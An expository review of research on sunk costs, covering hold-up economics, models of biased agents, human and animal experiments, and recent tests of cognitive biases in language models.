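In the hold-up problem, people fail to invest because a partner can take part of the return once the investment is sunk. Suppose you can spend 6 on a venture that will produce 10, but only if a partner cooperates after you've spent the money, and you have no contract. If the two of you would split the 10 equally, you would get back 5 and lose 1. So you don't invest, and the two of you miss out on a total gain of 4.

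Now suppose that you both think it fair to repay the 6 first and share the remaining 4. You receive 8 and come out 2 ahead, your partner also gains 2, and you invest. Carmichael and MacLeod (2003), in *Caring About Sunk Costs*, show that regard for sunk costs can lead to efficient investment in this way. MacLeod (2007), in *Can Contract Theory Explain Social Preferences?*, gives the rule for two partners who may both invest. If they spend *C*₁ and *C*₂ and produce *S*, the first partner's fair share is

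*C*₁ + (*S* − *C*₁ − *C*₂)/2.

Each partner gets their own costs back plus half of the profit, so each gains most when the total profit is as large as possible. If you wasted money by spending 7 to produce the same 10, you would gain only 1.5.

A fixed split of 70 to 30 in favor of the investor would also have made this venture worthwhile for you, since you would get back 7. But it would fail if the investment cost 8, whereas the fair-share rule would give you 9. A rule has to take account of costs to work for many different ventures, which helps to explain why Carmichael and MacLeod find that their solution is the only efficient one when the environment is complex enough.

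In MacLeod's version, the partners each name the share they want after they have spent the money. If their demands add up to more than the venture produced, both get nothing. Suppose it produced 10. If you are sure to demand 8, your partner's best demand is 2, but if your partner is sure to demand 5, your best demand is also 5. Several splits can therefore last once people expect them, and a shared belief about sunk costs can settle which one they expect. Even two people who look only to the future would follow the fair-share rule if each expected the other to.

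Expectations aren't enough to protect your investment if your partner can make a final offer. Suppose they offer you 1 and you get nothing if you refuse. If you look only forward, you accept, and if you had foreseen this, you wouldn't have invested. If you would angrily refuse anything less than 8, and your partner knows this, you can expect a better offer. MacLeod gives the example of a plumber who comes to a house without agreeing a price. If the owner tries to pay too little, the plumber is likely to get upset and leave, even though he has no other job to go to. He loses the fee that day, but his temper protects the return on his training and journey.

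To solve the hold-up problem, an investor has to insist on repayment and be ready to abandon the investment if she doesn't get it. A sunk-cost weight would make hold-up worse because it makes her less willing to abandon the investment. An investor with a λ of 0.25 who has spent 6 feels a penalty of 1.5 for walking away, so she would accept an offer of nothing and even pay up to 1.5 more to see the venture finished. A partner who knew this could exploit her more easily than an investor with a λ of zero.

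The rule also depends on each partner seeing what the other has spent, though they needn't be able to prove it in court. If you spent 6 but convinced your partner you had spent 8, you would receive 9 and gain 3 instead of 2.

People seem to think about fairness in roughly this way. MacLeod cites a survey by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler in which people objected to a hardware store raising the price of snow shovels after a snowstorm, but accepted higher prices when the store's costs had gone up.

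It is harder to explain how such a norm could begin. MacLeod points out that the fair-share rule gives the terms the partners would have agreed to if they had met before investing, which explains why the rule is useful once people have it. But suppose most people demand an equal split. An investor who insists on 8 gets it from partners who follow the fair-share rule and gets nothing from the rest, so she breaks even only if three quarters of her partners follow it. The norm might start in a family or a village where people mostly deal with one another, but someone who followed it alone among strangers would lose money and probably give up.

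A norm of repaying sunk costs can persist under the right conditions, but two models of how norms evolve give further reason to doubt that evolution reliably produces one. Both are used to find conventions that last when people occasionally experiment or make mistakes. In *Hold-up and the evolution of investment and bargaining norms*, Dawid and MacLeod found that which division of the surplus lasts doesn't depend on how people invest, so efficient norms generally fail to evolve. They suggest that this may be why people need institutions such as firms. In Robles's *Evolution, Investment, and Bargaining* (2023), people can leave a partner for a new one but lose their investment if they do. The more an investment costs in this model, the smaller the investor's share of what it produces, and people invest too little.

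A sense of fairness can cause the problem. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why people's sense of (un)fairness can harm their own interests* (2022) reports research in which concerns about fairness hindered mutually beneficial investment. The venture that turns 6 into 10 won't get investment if the parties believe fairness means an equal split, but it can go ahead if they believe fairness means repaying costs first.

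MacLeod also shows that feeling slightly bad about breaking an agreement can support a lot of trade if the buyer pays after delivery. Suppose that goods of quality *q* cost the seller *q* to make and are worth 4√*q* to the buyer, so the best quality is 4. Suppose also that breaking an agreement feels like a loss of 0.25 to the buyer, and that a buyer who fails to pay gets no further deliveries.

In the last round the buyer has no future trade to protect and will pay only 0.25, so the seller delivers a quality of 0.25. The buyer still gains 1.75. In the round before, a buyer who failed to pay would lose that 1.75 as well as feel bad, so they can be trusted to pay up to 2. One round earlier they can be trusted to pay more than 4, and trade is fully efficient up to that point. If the buyer paid in advance and had to rely on the seller's equally weak conscience, quality would be 0.25 in every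 round. The buyer who pays after delivery is paying a debt, like Parfit's hitchhiker, and doesn't need to give weight to sunk costs to do so.

### What the weight costs

Kleinberg and colleagues (2021) studied how sunk-cost bias harms agents who move through a project step by step, without knowing where each step will lead. The agents receive a reward, R, if they reach the goal, and can stop at any point if they accept a penalty set by a parameter, λ. The paper compares naive agents, who don't know they have the bias, with sophisticated agents, who do.

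Their first example is a slot machine with a one in three chance of paying $10. The casino charges $3 for the first round and $4 for the second. An unbiased gambler plays once, for an expected gain of 33 cents, and stops. A naive gambler with a λ of 1/3 also plans to play once. If he loses, stopping feels like a loss of $1, and playing again has an expected loss of only 67 cents, so he plays again. Over both rounds he can expect to lose 11 cents. A sophisticated gambler foresees that she would play again after a loss, so she never starts. She loses nothing but misses the favorable first round.

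Naive agents can do far worse. Suppose one has spent 100, has a λ of 0.25 and no longer has any chance of a reward. Stopping feels like a loss of 25. The next step costs slightly less than that, and the agent takes it because it doesn't expect to be biased in the future and so believes it will then be able to stop without penalty. After the step, however, stopping feels like a loss of about 31. If the cost of each step keeps rising in line with the penalty, the agent will have spent about 930 after ten steps. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that such losses can grow exponentially with the size of the project.

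A sophisticated agent never begins a project on which it expects to lose, so the most it can do is miss out on a gain. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that its expected payoff falls short of an unbiased agent's by at most

λ/(1 + λ) × *R*.

With a λ of 0.25 and a reward of 100, the sophisticated agent misses out on at most 20 compared with the unbiased agent. The proof uses a third agent, which copies the unbiased agent until the unbiased agent would stop. After that, the copying agent goes on only if it expects to lose no more than λ times what it has already spent. Its extra losses are therefore at most λ times what the unbiased agent spends on attempts that fail, and the sophisticated agent always does at least as well as the copying agent. The unbiased agent can't be spending much on failures if it expects a large gain, and the sophisticated agent loses little by staying out if that expected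 gain is small.

The limit is lower for projects in which each step either succeeds or leads to the next step, like a series of attempts to develop a product. The shortfall is at most λ*R*/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718, which comes to roughly 9 in the same example. Kleinberg and colleagues suspect that no project has a larger shortfall than this when λ is between 0 and 1, but they do not prove it.

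Working out what to do is also hard for a sophisticated agent. An unbiased agent can work backwards from the end of the project, finding the best choice at each point, because that choice is the same however the agent got there. But a sophisticated agent's later choices depend on how much it will have spent by then, which can differ for every route. If each of 20 unexpected bills may or may not arrive, there are more than a million combinations to consider.

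Kleinberg and colleagues prove that finding the agent's best plan is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a family of counting problems that computer scientists don't expect to solve quickly in general. One example is counting the sets of objects that fit in a knapsack with a weight limit. Finding the best plan is easier when costs are small whole numbers, because many routes then have the same total cost. A naive agent avoids the difficulty by planning as though it were unbiased, but this mistaken assumption also leads it to plan badly.

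These results measure only the harm of attending to sunk costs, because Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately chose situations in which doing so is irrational. In those situations, the agent can't gain a partner's trust or overcome laziness by attending to sunk costs.

### What a perfect memory would replace

Suppose we gave all these agents a complete and reliable record of the past. The developer could look up her old forecast and ignore her receipts. Someone searching for the key would need only a list of the empty boxes, whoever had paid to open them. Hong and Zhao's later self would know the odds and learn nothing from the tattoo, although present bias would still make them quit too often. In these cases past spending stands in for missing information, and a good record would do the same job with fewer mistakes. (The manager with a reputation to protect is a similar case, except that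 other people are the ones who lack the information.)

A habit of weighing sunk costs that began as a substitute for memory may persist when people no longer need it. Baliga and Ely call this tendency a "kludge" and expect people who have it to show it even when they remember everything, and sometimes in the wrong direction. That would fit the behavior of the students who abandoned projects they knew to be worth 12.

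The farmer who is tempted away from the field, Nozick's ticket buyer on a lazy night, and the investor who faces a final offer of 1 already know everything relevant about the past, so better records wouldn't help them. They benefit from a disposition that changes what they will do later or what other people expect them to do. Removing it would leave them worse off unless they could replace it with a contract, a deposit or some other device.

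But the three need different dispositions. The farmer has to see the remaining work as lighter than it is, and the investor has to be willing to quit despite what she has spent. Only the ticket buyer benefits from a stopping penalty that grows with past spending. The same penalty ruins Kleinberg and colleagues' naive agent, which remembers exactly what it has spent and would be safer with a spending limit that it couldn't later raise.

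## Experiments and field records on people and animals

Economists can work out when it would be beneficial to give weight to sunk costs, but finding out whether people and animals do so takes experiments. A good experiment varies what someone has already spent and keeps their future prospects the same, as in the case of the found opera ticket. Several of the best-known experiments don't meet this standard.

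### Imaginary projects

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, gave college students in Ohio and Oregon short stories and asked what they would do. In one story, the student is president of an airline company that is developing a plane radar can't detect. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a plane that also evades radar and is faster and more economical. The students said whether the company should spend the last $1 million. Other students read versions in which the company hadn't started the project, or in which they weren't the company's president.

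| Version of the story | Would spend the money |
|---|---|
| You are president, 90% complete, $1 million to finish | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| You are president, nothing spent, $1 million to build | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| You are president, nothing spent, $10 million to build | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Someone else's company, 90% complete, $1 million to finish | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Someone else's company, nothing spent, $1 million to build | 2 of 37 (5%) |

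The differences are very large, but the versions differ in more than past spending. In the first, another $1 million buys a finished $10 million plane. In the second, it buys a $1 million plane, and in the third, a $10 million plane costs the full $10 million. Arkes and Blumer never asked whether to finish a nearly complete plane that the company had received for free. Some students may have thought that finishing the plane was a bargain, as finishing a half-built bridge often is. When Arkes and Blumer asked other students how likely the plane was to succeed, the average answer was 41 out of 100 for the nearly finished plane and 34 for the $1 million plane. The higher estimate could be wishful thinking, or a reasonable guess about a plane with ten times the budget.

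In another question, Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. The trips turn out to be on the same weekend, and neither ticket can be returned or sold. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. But when Arkes and Blumer changed the story so that a radio station was giving away one of the two trips, 44 of 86 chose the more expensive one. These students had no sunk cost, so the higher price may have appealed to people for some other reason, such as suggesting a better trip.

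Arkes and Blumer also asked 181 more students the original ski question to see whether economics courses made them less likely to choose Michigan. About a third chose Michigan whether or not they had studied economics, even when their economics professor handed out the question in class.

The cleanest question in "The Psychology of Sunk Cost" is about two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5. A friend cancels, and you have to eat one and throw the other away. Most students had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one. Since the dinners are identical, the price already paid can only break a tie, so the question doesn't show that anyone would give something up to avoid waste.

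In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, business students who felt responsible for a failed investment put more money into the same option than students whose first decision had succeeded, according to Arkes and Blumer. This is escalation of commitment, but it needn't be a sunk-cost effect. The students may have wanted to prove themselves right, or thought that a struggling business needed the money more than a thriving one. Arkes and Blumer's own evidence on responsibility is mixed. In a question about an unfinished plane, people were more willing to complete it when they imagined being president of the company, but a question about ski trips gave much the same result whoever had paid.

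Other researchers have replicated the result of at least one classic sunk-cost question. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated tests of 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. In one test, people imagined having a ticket to see their favorite football team on a freezing day and rated how likely they were to go. Some imagined they had paid for the ticket, and others imagined they had got it free. The original study had found only a marginal difference between the two groups, but the difference appeared again in the much larger replication.

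Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 results from studies published between 1976 and 2013. On average, a sunk cost raised the tendency to continue by half a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical person with a sunk cost is more inclined to continue than about 69% of people without one. The effect was 0.58 standard deviations for decisions about using something already paid for and 0.44 for decisions about putting more money into a project, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

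The results varied far more than chance would explain, and most came from hypothetical stories. Roth and colleagues calculate that 148 unpublished studies with no effect would be needed to bring the average effect down to 0.2. Fewer would be enough if some of them had found the opposite effect, as at least one later experiment did.

### Real effort and real money

Howard, Sehl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind* that people answering a hypothetical question are predicting their own behavior. To see what people actually do, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) ran a preregistered experiment with real payoffs, described in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*. They randomly assigned 528 American online workers to three groups.

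The largest group had to count letters in blocks of Latin words under time pressure. Those who did well enough earned a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10. They then got an unexpected offer to swap it, at no cost, for a ticket with a 20% chance of winning the same $10. The second group received the 10% ticket without working for it and got the same offer. The third group chose between the two tickets.

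| How people got the worse ticket | Kept or chose it |
|---|---|
| Earned it by counting letters | 62 of 268 (23%) |
| Received it for nothing | 14 of 197 (7%) |
| Had neither ticket to begin with | 0 of 25 |

This test is close to ideal because the second ticket is better in the only respect that matters, so nobody could reasonably find the two hard to rank. Keeping the first ticket also doesn't help anyone else or redeem any worthwhile aim. The second group is important too, since people often value things more just because they own them. Ownership seems to account for about a third of the effect, and the work for the remaining 16 percentage points.

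Some of those who kept the worse ticket may have been tired or inattentive after the task. They tended to have scored lower on it, which would fit inattention and makes pride in their performance an unlikely explanation. The third group's results don't rule this out, because the group was small and its members hadn't done the counting. Even if one person in ten would choose the worse ticket by mistake, a group of 25 would contain no such person about 7% of the time.

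Other experiments with real stakes have found little or no effect. Roth and colleagues describe a computer game by Daniel Friedman and colleagues in which players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure. Most players ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) note that an earlier sunk-cost finding about mental effort has repeatedly failed to replicate.

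Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the reverse of the usual sunk cost effect. Their participants made a first investment in a project and then decided whether to put in more. The larger the first investment, the less likely they were to continue. The usual effect appeared when the researchers used hypothetical stories. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Still in search of the sunk cost bias* (2020), even people who showed a strong bias in the stories showed the reverse when investing. Baliga and Ely's MBA students behaved similarly when they could see what a project was worth.

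These results may be compatible. The online workers could keep what they had earned without spending anything more, whereas the investors in Negrini and colleagues' study had to put in more money to continue. People may be reluctant to give up something they have worked for, but become more careful with their money after spending a lot. If so, the ordinary sunk-cost weight λ describes them poorly, because it treats giving up a ticket and refusing to spend more as the same kind of stopping.

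It is also unclear whether the effect grows with the amount spent, as λ implies. Roth and colleagues cite an experiment by Howard Garland in which people's willingness to fund a project rose steadily with the share of its budget already spent. But a project that has used 90% of its budget usually looks nearly finished too. Several later experiments separated spending from progress. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, Gwern's long skeptical review of the research, reports that being close to completion mattered more than the money spent.

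### Do animals honor sunk costs?

Biologists were arguing about the Concorde fallacy before most psychologists took it up. In 1972 Robert Trivers proposed that mothers are less likely than fathers to desert their young because they have invested more in them. Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle replied in 1976 that parents should care about how much investment their young still need, rather than how much they have already received. An older chick is worth protecting because it will soon be independent.

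The psychologists Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton reviewed the evidence in 1999 and found no clear case of the sunk cost fallacy in animals. Gwern describes one experiment they relied on, in which Dario Maestripieri and Enrico Alleva had mother mice raise litters of four or eight pups for eight days. The researchers then removed four pups from some of the larger litters and introduced a strange male a few hours later. Mothers left with four of their eight pups defended them no more fiercely than mothers who had only ever had four, while mothers who still had eight fought harder. This suggests that how hard the mothers fought depended on how many pups they currently had rather than on how much work they had put into raising them.

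Arkes and Ayton also had to explain some apparent exceptions. Digger wasps fight over a burrow in proportion to the food they have put there themselves, even if another wasp has put in more. Arkes and Ayton suggest that a wasp can't assess the total and knows only its own contribution. If so, the wasp uses its past effort as a rough measure of future value, much as Baliga and Ely's forgetful investor uses receipts.

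In a newer set of experiments, mice, rats and people did nearly the same task. Brian Sweis and colleagues published the main results in 2018 in *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs in Mice, Rats, and Humans*. Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022) describe the task in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*. A mouse or rat has a limited time to run round a circuit of four "restaurants", each with a different flavor of food. At the entrance to each one, the pitch of a tone indicates how long the food will take, from 1 to 30 seconds. The countdown starts only when the animal moves from this offer zone into a wait zone. It can leave the wait zone at any time, but then it loses the food. People do the same thing on a computer, waiting for short videos to download.

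To test for a sunk-cost effect, the researchers compared moments when the remaining wait was the same but the time already waited differed. Suppose an animal accepts a 15-second wait for food and has 10 seconds left. On another visit, it accepts a 25-second wait for the same food and again has 10 seconds left. It has now waited 15 seconds instead of 5, which should make no difference if only the future matters. But in all three species, those who had waited longer were more likely to stay.

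Time in the offer zone didn't have this effect, even though it used up the same limited session. A later experiment on mice, *Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex*, had the same result. Sweis and colleagues suggest that animals evaluate an offer differently when deciding whether to accept it than when deciding whether to carry on, and that sunk costs affect only the second evaluation. A simpler possible explanation is that the animal doesn't treat time in the offer zone as spent on the food, because that time brings the food no closer. Either way, the animals aren't responding to lost time in general.

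They also responded to time already waited only in some situations. In the later mouse experiment, the effect was absent while no offer was longer than 15 seconds and appeared only after offers of up to 30 seconds were introduced. Redish and colleagues found that it was concentrated in bad deals, where an animal had accepted a longer wait than it usually would for that food. Time already waited stopped making a difference once the remaining wait was short enough that the animal would normally have accepted it. This pattern was clear in mice, rats and people tested online, but not in people tested in person. The effect therefore mostly keeps animals in waits they would have done better to refuse.

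### The problem of who is still waiting

Torben Ott and colleagues proposed another explanation, which Redish and colleagues discuss. An animal's appetite varies from visit to visit, and it will accept a long wait only when it is especially keen. So the animals with 10 seconds left of a 25-second wait are keener on average than those with 10 seconds left of a 15-second wait.

Suppose a mouse is keen on half its visits and lukewarm on the rest. When keen, it accepts any wait and never leaves early. When lukewarm, it refuses waits of more than 20 seconds and gives up on half of the others with 10 seconds to go. Overall, it stays past that point on 75% of 15-second waits and on 100% of 25-second waits, which it accepts only when keen. The mouse gives no weight to the time it has spent, but the longer wait appears to have made it more persistent.

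Redish and colleagues tested this explanation by simulating Ott and colleagues' model with an agent that accepted every offer. This removed much of the difference in keenness, but the apparent sunk-cost effect was just as strong. They traced the effect to how the simulated agent quits. The longer it has waited, the further its motivation has to fall before it gives up. So Ott and colleagues had unintentionally built a response to time spent into their model.

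This weakens Ott and colleagues' case, but it doesn't prove that real animals aren't sorted by keenness. A cleaner experiment would hold animals for a random length of time and only then let them choose whether to wait another 10 seconds. Keen animals would then be as common after long waits as after short ones. The same worry applies to *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice*, in which mice kept pressing a lever for food long after switching to another would have been better. A mouse that has already pressed many times may just be hungry.

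*Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* gives some support to the idea that the wait itself matters. In this human version of the task, people waited for videos with something else to distract them, and their sensitivity to time spent depended on whether they were paying attention to the wait. Together, the waiting experiments make it hard to maintain that animals never show a sunk-cost effect. But the effect in mice seems to be limited to particular situations, and it was absent in the mothers Maestripieri and Alleva studied, which had much more at stake.

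### Theater tickets and bed nets

Outside the laboratory, people who pay more for something usually wanted it more in the first place. To avoid this confound, Arkes and Blumer randomly varied the price of season tickets at the Ohio University Theater. The first 60 buyers for the 1982–83 season came to the window expecting to pay $15. Some paid that, while others got $2 or $7 off and were told by the seller that the discount was part of a promotion. Arkes and Blumer left out six people who had bought as couples, and counted the ticket stubs after each play.

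| Average number of tickets used | First five plays | Last five plays |
|---|---|---|
| Paid $15 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| Paid $13 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| Paid $8 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets than people with a discount. This is thin evidence, though many accounts of the sunk-cost effect treat it as the best real-life demonstration. Each group had fewer than 20 people. The difference was statistically significant only on the one-sided test that Arkes and Blumer used, and the effect of price over the whole season was not significant. They split the season because they thought price might matter more in one half than in the other, but testing each half separately gave them two chances to find a difference. Friedman and colleagues, whom Gwern quotes, knew of no attempt to repeat the experiment.

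The $2 and $7 discounts reduced attendance by almost the same amount, though the larger one should have reduced it much more if people gave weight to what they had paid. An unexpected promotion of any size may have made the plays seem less desirable.

Larger randomized studies in Africa have found no similar effect. Nava Ashraf and colleagues sold a water purification product to households in Zambia at different prices, and those who paid more were no more likely to use it. Gwern cites two studies of insecticide-treated bed nets in which people who paid a subsidized price used them no more than people who got them free. In one of these studies, the same households showed a sunk-cost effect when they answered hypothetical questions.

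Roth and colleagues think the Zambian result is weak evidence against the sunk cost effect, because people can store the product and use it later, and because nothing drew their attention to the price. That is a fair point, but it also limits what believers in the effect can claim, since people in everyday life often own things they can use later and are rarely reminded what they paid.

### Basketball players and company takeovers

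In the NBA draft, teams take turns choosing new players, so an early choice uses up a valuable opportunity. Researchers can't randomize which players are chosen early, but they have detailed records of how well each one plays. Staw and Ha Hoang reported in 1995 that coaches gave early choices more playing time than their performance justified. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber reanalyzed the data in 1999 and found a weaker effect.

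Gwern objects that nobody has shown that this extra playing time, perhaps 10 to 20 minutes a game, made the teams lose any games. It is also hard to be sure that the coaches were wrong, because they see players in training, and an early pick is evidence that several experts once thought highly of a player. A coach may also use a player to please the executive who picked him. The study therefore shows that draft position predicts playing time, but not that coaches were honoring a sunk cost.

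UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions* reports research by Marius Guenzel on publicly held firms that bought other businesses. He said that under standard economic assumptions, sunk costs should have no relationship with whether a firm later sells a business it has bought, but he found that they did. This is evidence that past costs influence real investment decisions, but it doesn't establish whether managers dislike wasting the firm's money or dislike admitting that they paid too much, which could damage their careers.

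### How quickly a payment loses its force

Nozick's ticket buyer needs her payment to still influence her on the night of the play. The theater experiment suggests that this influence might last for months, since the difference appeared over the first six months but not in the next three. Roth and colleagues found a similar pattern across many studies of goods and services that people had already paid for. With other features of the studies held constant, the sunk-cost effect was 0.60 standard deviations smaller after a medium delay than after a short one, and 0.69 smaller after a long one. These reductions are about as large as the average effect, although the estimates are imprecise.

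Two studies looked directly at the effect of delay after payment. John Gourville and Dilip Soman found that people were most inclined to attend a basketball game when they had paid for it recently. Alan Dick and Kenneth Lord found that customers who paid a higher membership fee rented more, but that the fee lost its influence over time.

Our ticket buyer's penalty of 6 for staying home outweighed her laziness of 4. If her sunk-cost weight has halved by the night of the play, the penalty is only 3 and she stays home. She would do better to pay shortly before the play, or to pay for a series of plays in installments. But Roth and colleagues point out that health clubs and swimming pools with limited space can gain by selling tickets well in advance, because fewer buyers will turn up.

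Roth and colleagues found that the sunk cost effect was larger when delays were longer in decisions about whether to put more money into a project. They suggest that people may count the time spent on a project as a further investment. The weight people give to past costs could therefore be weakest for a ticket bought long ago, which is where Nozick wants to use it, and strongest for projects that have been going on for years.

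Even a large effect of price on attendance wouldn't show that prepayment is a good commitment device. The theater's customers didn't choose to pay more to make themselves go, and nobody asked whether they were glad they went. To test Nozick's idea, researchers would have to find people who want to bind themselves, randomly vary how much they pay in advance, and later ask them whether it helped. An experiment with refundable deposits wouldn't test this, because deposits also work on people who ignore sunk costs.

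### What people expect of one another

A tendency to honor sunk costs can support a credible commitment only if other people know about it. Howard and colleagues tested whether people expect this tendency with a story about Pax, who has collected two identical-looking rocks, one easy to get and the other hard. Pax can keep only one. They asked 90 adults which rock Pax would keep if Pax were an adult, a six-year-old, a baby, an elephant, a raccoon, a chicken or a robot.

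People expected an adult to keep the rock that had been hard to get, and were more confident of this than they were for any other character. They didn't expect babies or animals to do the same. People who thought a character could see actions as wasteful were more likely to expect that character to keep the hard-won rock. In a second experiment with 220 people, half predicted which rock Pax would go and get in the first place. Their answers were quite different from the predictions about which rock Pax would keep, so the predictions about sunk costs didn't come from a general belief that some characters care more about costs.

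People expected the robot to keep the hard-won rock in the first experiment but not in the second. An AI agent that honored sunk costs might therefore have to show that it does so before anyone relied on it.

These expectations seem to develop with age. In *Young Children Do Not Anticipate That Sunk Costs Lead to Irrational Choices*, adults expected a character's choice to depend on past effort, but children aged four to six did not. People may also be rewarded for meeting the expectation. Howard and colleagues cite research by Charles Dorison and colleagues in which people put more trust in those who honored sunk costs.

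That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build trust on the tendency, but the rocks were identical, so this is another case in which the options were equally good. Expecting someone to keep the hard-won rock doesn't mean expecting them to finish a contract at a loss. People also mispredict their own behavior. Participants in Negrini and colleagues' experiment thought a larger investment would make them more likely to continue, but it made them less likely. If other people make the same mistake about them, they may get more trust than they deserve, at least until a partner has seen them quit.

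Olivola (2018), in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, found in eight experiments with 6,076 participants that people also respond to other people's sunk costs. Doody's view that people honor sunk costs to hide their own misfortunes doesn't easily explain this result, since another person's spending doesn't reflect badly on them. Kelly's idea that we may want other people's efforts not to have been in vain fits the result better, although a general dislike of waste would explain it too.

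### Learning, organizations and not thinking

Gwern accepts that ignoring sunk costs is right in a simple model, but doubts that honoring them does individuals much harm. One of his review's two alternative explanations for many apparent cases of sunk-cost behavior is that large organizations persist for political reasons. The Concorde may have been a mistake for Britain and France, but the politicians and officials who kept it going had their own interests to protect. Gwern also cites an unpublished study in which firms were more likely to cancel projects after the top managers left. The new managers may have felt no attachment to the old spending, or they may have wanted the money for their own projects.

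His other explanation is that persistence helps people learn, because someone who drops every project as soon as a better one appears never finds out how any of them would have turned out. Felix Hoeffler has argued that persistence can be worthwhile for this reason, especially for people who dislike uncertainty. Gwern's review lists several experiments in which the sunk-cost effect shrank or disappeared when people could learn from feedback. Gwern also predicts that young people, who have the most to learn, will persist more than old people. Roth and colleagues found a smaller effect in older people for things already paid for, but not for continuing projects.

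Neither explanation fits Ronayne and colleagues' lottery-ticket experiment. The workers made a single choice, had no employer to impress and could learn nothing useful by keeping the worse ticket. Yet those who had worked for that ticket were three times as likely to keep it as those who had received it free. At most, learning could explain why people have such a habit. The theater subscribers had no organization to protect either, though the evidence for that result is much weaker.

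The randomized evidence gives more support to Gwern's claim that the harm is small. Keeping the worse ticket cost a worker an average of $1, and the African households didn't show the effect. Gwern also reports that people's answers to sunk-cost questions only weakly predict bad outcomes in their lives, such as bankruptcy or missed flights. But that may be partly because the questions are poor. In one study of children that he cites, answers to two sunk-cost questions correlated at only 0.17. Even answers to Ronayne and colleagues' carefully chosen set of eight questions correlated at only 0.26 with what people did with their lottery tickets.

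Gwern's third and last explanation is that people who honor sunk costs often haven't thought about whether continuing is worthwhile. He points to experiments in which setting a budget or spelling out the cost of continuing reduced the sunk cost effect. Ronayne and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their participants took a test whose questions have tempting wrong answers, and those who scored one standard deviation higher were 11 or 12 percentage points less likely to keep the worse ticket. Scores on a test of abstract puzzle-solving made no difference once the researchers took verbal reasoning into account.

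If this explanation is right, the tendency is a weak basis for a commitment. The ticket buyer who stops to think on a lazy night may decide to stay home. Someone whose partner is counting on their reluctance to waste money may quit if asked to work out what finishing will cost.

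## Written decision scenarios given to language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text written by people. That text includes many stories about people who kept spending money on something that was failing because they had already spent so much, and many textbooks explaining why they shouldn't have. Either could influence how a model responds to such a choice, so researchers have started giving models the kind of written question that psychologists give to students.

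The cleanest design uses two versions of a prompt, the text the model responds to. In one, the firm from our numerical example has spent 60 on its half-finished project, and in the other it got the same project for free. A model's answers usually vary between attempts, so researchers give it each version many times. If the model chooses to finish the project in 30 of 100 trials when the firm has paid and in 10 of 100 when it hasn't, the sunk-cost effect is 20 percentage points.

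Language models are convenient subjects because they cost little and can answer both versions of a scenario without remembering the first. But 2,000 answers from one model to one question are more like one person's answers on 2,000 occasions than the answers of 2,000 people. They measure precisely how the model responds to that question but provide much less evidence about how it would respond to a different one.

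### Who decided, or what was spent?

Many of the studies don't use this design. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases with 30,000 short management scenarios, at a total cost of $793.55. The models are long out of date, but other researchers still use the scenarios.

One of the 30 biases is escalation of commitment. The model reads about a past decision and evidence that it was a mistake, then rates how strongly it intends to change the decision. One version describes the decision as the model's own, and the other describes it as someone else's. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, scored 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. A high score would suggest that a model is reluctant to reverse its own decisions. It wouldn't show that the model honors sunk costs, because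 the two versions don't differ in what anyone has spent.

Their test of "mental accounting" is closer to a sunk-cost test. In one version, an investment has been lost and the model decides whether to make it again. In the other, the same amount has been lost in some unrelated way, and the model decides whether to make the investment. GPT-4o scored 0.74. The test is based on a classic question about theater tickets, in which people are less willing to buy a ticket if they have just lost one than if they have lost the same amount in cash. Here the past cost discourages people from going on, and Doody's wide definition also counts this as honoring the cost.

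The models also showed a strong preference for change in some of the other tests. When people have to sell one of two investments, they tend to sell the one that has gone up, but the models mostly sold the one that had gone down.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection as covering sunk costs, but none of the collection's 30 tests is a sunk-cost test. The paper's own results for three models combine several kinds of judgment into a single figure, so they can't be used to assess sunk costs either.

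Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, studied escalation in more depth. They ran 6,500 trials on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, using versions of Barry Staw's investment task. The model plays a finance executive who gives $10 million in research funding to one of a company's two divisions. Five years later, the model divides another $20 million between them. In half of the trials, a predecessor made the first choice instead.

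| Average given to the division that got the first $10 million | It had done badly | It had done well |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor chose it | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

Staw found that people gave the most to a failing division they had chosen themselves, whereas the model gave such a division the least. However, the gap between $4.65 million and $5.18 million is tiny compared with the effect of the division's performance.

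This comparison doesn't measure a sunk-cost effect, because the company had already put $10 million into the division in both cases. It may not measure the effect of responsibility either, because Barkett and colleagues warned only the executive who had made the first choice that senior managers were watching closely and that keeping the job depended on sound judgment. That warning could explain why the model was slightly harder on its own failures. The prompts also told the model to go by expected future earnings, which is close to telling it to follow the forward-looking rule.

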